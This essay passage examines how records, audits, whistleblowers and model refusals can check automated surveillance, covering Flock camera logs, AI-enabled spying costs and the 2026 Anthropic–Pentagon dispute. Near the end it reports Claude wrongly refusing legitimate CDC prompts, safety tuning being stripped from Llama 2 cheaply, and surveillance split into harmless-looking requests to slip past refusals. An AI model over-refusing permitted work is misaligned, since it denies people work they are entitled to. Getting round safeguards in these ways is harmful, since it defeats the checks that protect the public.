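Flock's number-plate cameras are a more encouraging example. When police search another agency's cameras, the system logs the search and the reason the officer typed, and the agency that owns the cameras can obtain the log. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media published an analysis of such a log from the police in Danville, Illinois. The log contained more than 4,000 searches possibly linked to immigration enforcement, many with reasons such as "ICE" or "immigration". Illinois law prohibits using plate data for that purpose.

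The logs also showed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving as its reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Records released later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation concerning the fetus. Outsiders asked questions because of the typed reason, but they needed other documents to establish what the search was for.

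In response to these disclosures, Illinois officials began an audit, Flock restricted searches of cameras in the state, and some cities ended their contracts. In August, the company also paused its trial programmes with federal agencies.

The check worked because the software recorded searches automatically, a second agency held a copy of the log, and public-records law let journalists read it. An officer could not hide a search just by deleting the entry. But an officer could type "investigation" as the reason, as many did, and a reader of the log would learn very little. Requiring a case number would help, because an auditor could then compare a sample of searches with the case files. The log also did nothing to stop the searches at the time. A supervisor could be required to approve the reason before a sensitive search, such as a nationwide search for a person not suspected of a crime.

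### The records an inspector needs

New Orleans and Flock show that a log is only as useful as its coverage and the independence of whoever reads it. Four kinds of record answer different questions:

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and alert logs | Who used the system, on whom, and why | Searches by outsiders may be missing, and reasons may be vague |
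| Reviewers' rejection rates | Whether reviewers approve more errors than they could by checking | The figure means little without an independent error rate |
| Samples of unflagged material | What the software misses | True cases are so rare that a small sample may contain none |
| Results of appeals and complaints | Faults that affect particular people or rules | People who never learned of the decision are absent |

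Logs should also record the software version and threshold used for each alert, and whether the result came from another organisation. The inspector should hold a copy that the operator cannot edit, and the operator should keep the log past the deadline for complaints. Otherwise, a person who spends six months in jail because of a false match may find that the evidence is gone.

Samples of unflagged material need planning. Suppose a platform leaves 10 million posts unflagged in a day. Of these, 100,000 scored just below the threshold for flagging, and 5% of those break the rules, as do 0.01% of the other 9.9 million. The platform has missed about 6,000 posts, but a simple random sample of 3,000 would contain only about two of them on average.

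The inspector could instead take 1,500 posts from each group. The sample of near misses would contain about 75 violations, which would put that group's total at roughly 3,900 to 6,100. The sample from the other group would probably contain none, but by the rule of 3 ÷ n, that group's true rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or nearly 20,000 missed posts. A small sample of near misses can therefore show whether the threshold is too strict, but it cannot show that the software is finding everything. If the software gives a new slur a very low score, only the second sample could include it, and users may report it sooner.

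Published data also need checking. The DSA requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database, which has fields for automated detection and automated decisions. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analyzed 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days and found that some entries contradicted the platforms' own transparency reports. X was the least consistent. A regulator can run the same comparison each year and ask for the original records when the two sources differ.

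Outside researchers can go further if they have access to platforms' internal data. Since October 2025, the DSA has let researchers approved by a regulator request this data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Before that, much of what outsiders knew came from leaks. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) notes that an error rate for Meta's terrorism detection became public only through the whistleblower Frances Haugen.

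Some material, such as private messages and abuse images, cannot leave the company. Researchers can still write a test and have cleared staff run it inside the company, with an inspector checking that they ran it as written. Police could run the same kind of test on old face searches. No general law in Britain or the United States gives researchers a right to request such a test, so a police force can refuse.

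## Surveillance that needs few people to run it

Frances Haugen could reveal the error rate of Meta's terrorism detection because she had worked at the company. Government surveillance has also needed employees, and any of them could refuse an order, talk to a reporter or testify. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former US Army captain, revealed that the Army had more than 1,000 plainclothes agents watching civilian politics in the United States. He then persuaded more than 100 former agents to describe their work, the Senate held hearings, and the Army cut the programme back. If software does the watching, a government has fewer people to pay, persuade and keep quiet.

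### Why labour limited spying

Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which collects data on where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, from spying, which requires understanding what they say. Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap by recording movements and purchases automatically, but spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the conversations.

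Schneier argues that AI removes this limit. An LLM can summarise a meeting, sort millions of conversations by topic and list who discussed what. It could map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing whom those people pass the instructions on to. A government that stores the conversations can also search them years later for people who didn't interest it at the time.

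Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a broader argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey and officials to carry out policy, and these people could stop a plan by refusing. If AI can do their work, a small group no longer needs their consent. The paper is mainly about seizing power, but its argument applies more easily to surveillance, because LLMs can already do much of the work of reading messages, while no machine can yet replace an army.

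### The cost of reading everything

In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated that university students spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, a million people produce 16 billion words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 64 million minutes, or about 133,000 eight-hour shifts, to read one day of their talk.

In 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and East Germany had about 16.4 million people. Reading everything those people said would have taken about 2.2 million readers a day, or 24 times the Stasi's staff. The whole staff could not have kept up with one million people.

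An LLM processes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, so 16 billion words come to about 21 billion tokens. The daily cost for a million people is

21,300 × price per million tokens

In 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and Anthropic charged $5 for its much more capable Claude Opus 4.5. The price of a given level of ability has been falling, so the same ability probably costs less today.

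| Price per million tokens | One million people, per day | All of East Germany, per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $2,100 | $35,000 |
| $1 | $21,000 | $350,000 |
| $5 | $107,000 | $1.7 million |

At the lowest price, having a model read a person's words for a year costs about 78 cents. The model's output costs extra, but a short summary of each conversation would add little.

Transcribing speech costs more than reading the transcript. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take about 107 minutes to say. OpenAI's Whisper transcription service launched at $0.006 a minute, which comes to $640,000 a day for a million people. Written messages need no transcription, and a government could transcribe speech for much less by running the free version of Whisper on its own computers. But it would still have to capture the speech, and most people don't yet have a microphone recording everything they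 say.

Reading is also only the start of an investigation. Suppose that 100 of the million people are planning something the government wants to stop, and that software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The software produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of the flags are correct. If each flag takes an investigator a day to check, the government needs about 1,090 investigators, less than 1% of the number of readers the software replaced. A government that only wants to frighten people could skip the checks.

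### What governments already do

Intelligence services already use plain-language video search. For example, an officer can ask for any vehicle that has passed the same spot several times in a short period. The Financial Times article that Schneier discusses draws on information from Israel, Iran and Russia.

In China, LLMs can catch posts that older censorship misses. Schneier described that censorship in 2023 as "coarse and easy to bypass" because it relied on particular words or phrases. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for an LLM that looked for politically sensitive posts. They included complaints about police extorting business owners, and an old saying about monkeys that scatter when their tree falls, which can hint at a leader's loss of power. A keyword list would probably miss the saying. The leak did not reveal who had built the system, but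 the files mentioned "public opinion work", a term for government censorship and propaganda.

The evidence on policing is more mixed. The Decoder reported that Chinese authorities are adding AI to old street cameras. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI's account is evidence that somebody wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that the system existed.

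Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could cancel. Software that does this has to distinguish support for Hamas from opposition to the war in Gaza, and a student could lose the right to stay if it makes a mistake.

People were still doing much of the related work. At a trial that July over the deportation of pro-Palestinian activists, a Homeland Security official testified that a team of analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, mostly from a website that profiles critics of Israel. The team had written reports on 100 to 200 people. In September the judge ruled that the government's policy violated the First Amendment. Officials who did the work had to testify, and the court learned partly from them how the government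 had chosen its targets.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to keep its models out of domestic mass surveillance, and the US government tried to remove the company from its supply chain. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

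The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

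The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether existing law was enough to prevent mass surveillance with AI. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could then assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

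The department also objected to a supplier having a say in how it used the product. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. There is a good democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But, as Amodei complained, allowing "all lawful uses" offers little protection where the law does not yet address what the technology can do.

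On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the agreement permits "all lawful purposes", but after public criticism the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers "deliberate" tracking with purchased data, the kind of data in Amodei's example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

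The added wording is a real improvement, but the meanings of "intentionally" and "deliberate" are open to dispute. If an analyst searched a large data set for a foreign suspect and also got detailed records of thousands of Americans, the department could say that it had not deliberately monitored them. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled messages that week raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wants.

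Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws to label it a supply chain risk. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin (2026) in California issued a preliminary injunction that restored the earlier position but left the department free to switch to other suppliers. She made her final ruling in August. A federal appeals court in Washington then reached the opposite result under the other law and upheld the label (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

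| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September, for the department, 2–1 |
| Was it unlawful retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Was the label justified? | No, the department had no real basis to fear sabotage | Yes, Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations |
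| Latest known position | Still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing pending on 20 November |

The dissenting judge in Washington wrote that honestly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle what surveillance the law allows, since both cases are about how the government treated the company.

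Meanwhile, the department's technology chief confirmed in September that 90% of its classified AI work had moved from Claude to other systems, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish within weeks. Anthropic's refusal therefore meant about seven months of work on the switch, but did not deprive the department of AI.

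### Human watchers seldom refused

One objection is that the human check was already weak. From 1945 to 1975, the main US telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of most international telegrams. Many employees must have handled them, but the programme lasted 30 years before investigators exposed it. Watchers have also abused their access for private reasons. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general listed 12 known cases of deliberate misuse from the previous ten years, several involving employees who had spied on partners or former partners.

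Automation should reduce this kind of abuse, because fewer employees have access. But rare refusals can still add up to a useful check when a programme needs many people. Suppose that each employee has a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of n employees does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

| Staff | Chance of exposure in a year |
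| --- | --- |
| 91,000, the whole Stasi | more than 99.9% |
| 2,192, its mail control | 20% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and exposure would have achieved little in East Germany, where the state controlled the press. A government can also choose 20 loyal people more carefully than 91,000, which would further lower the chance of exposure. The telegram programme partly fits this pattern, since only a few people at each company knew where the copies went.

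Some of the power to refuse may pass to the people who build AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though it competed with their employers. AI workers can object to a contract they know about, but they may never learn how a customer doing classified work uses the model.

### Automated systems can keep better records

Software can record every search, while a human listener can overhear something and leave no trace. Flock's logs are the best evidence for this objection, because journalists used them to find searches that police had no obligation to announce. An agency with many employees does not necessarily keep good records. After Edward Snowden copied a large number of NSA files in 2013, US officials said they might never know everything he had taken.

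The agency that runs a secret system usually controls its log. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the California court found that Anthropic could not see the scores. Nor could it directly see how the department was using the model. OpenAI says its arrangement differs because it runs its own safety software and involves staff with security clearances. This could let OpenAI detect a violation, and it puts some human witnesses back into the system. Those staff still could not legally describe classified work to the public, so an outside inspector would have to question them. The American privacy board that might do so has one member left.

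### Enforcement still takes people

A government gains little from finding dissidents if it cannot act against them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew about the protests, and armed forces stood ready but did not use force. The Berlin Wall fell a month later.

Xinjiang, in western China, shows how much labour mass detention takes even with extensive software. Leaked documents report that in one week in June 2017, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. The regional government had advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in about a year. Because the software supplied names faster, the authorities needed more staff to question and guard the people it flagged.

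Other penalties need hardly anyone to impose them, because they are only changes to a database. By the end of 2018, China had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets by people on official blacklists, many of them for unpaid debts. In spring 2025, US immigration officials, without using AI, ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a criminal records database and got about 6,400 matches. They told a judge that 10 to 20 employees had done the work. The government then ended the official student records of thousands of people, some of whom had only minor traffic offences or dismissed charges.

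The students noticed, and many of them sued. Judges ordered the government to restore some of the records, and it reversed the policy within weeks. The obstacle was the courts rather than a lack of employees. This objection is therefore strongest for arrests and detention, and much weaker for visas, bank accounts, travel and posts.

### AI systems that refuse

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and to check models for hidden loyalties. A model that refused unlawful surveillance could be a better check than a human watcher, because it would not fear losing its job and every copy would refuse.

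Models can refuse government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude mistakenly rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This shows a drawback of relying on models to refuse, because a customer whose legitimate work is often blocked has a good reason to switch off the safeguards.

Recognising surveillance is also hard. A request to summarise a conversation can look the same whether it comes from a business or a secret police force. An agency could divide a large programme into millions of such requests, none of which reveals the programme's purpose. Anthropic's ban on domestic mass surveillance was only a term in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

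A government that has its own copy of a model can remove the model's refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to do this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. Newer models may be harder to change in this way, but a government has far more money and can also train its own model.

Refusals by one company's model also have little effect if another company will do the work, whereas a law would bind every supplier. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It would have restricted the purchases in Amodei's example, but the Senate never voted on it.
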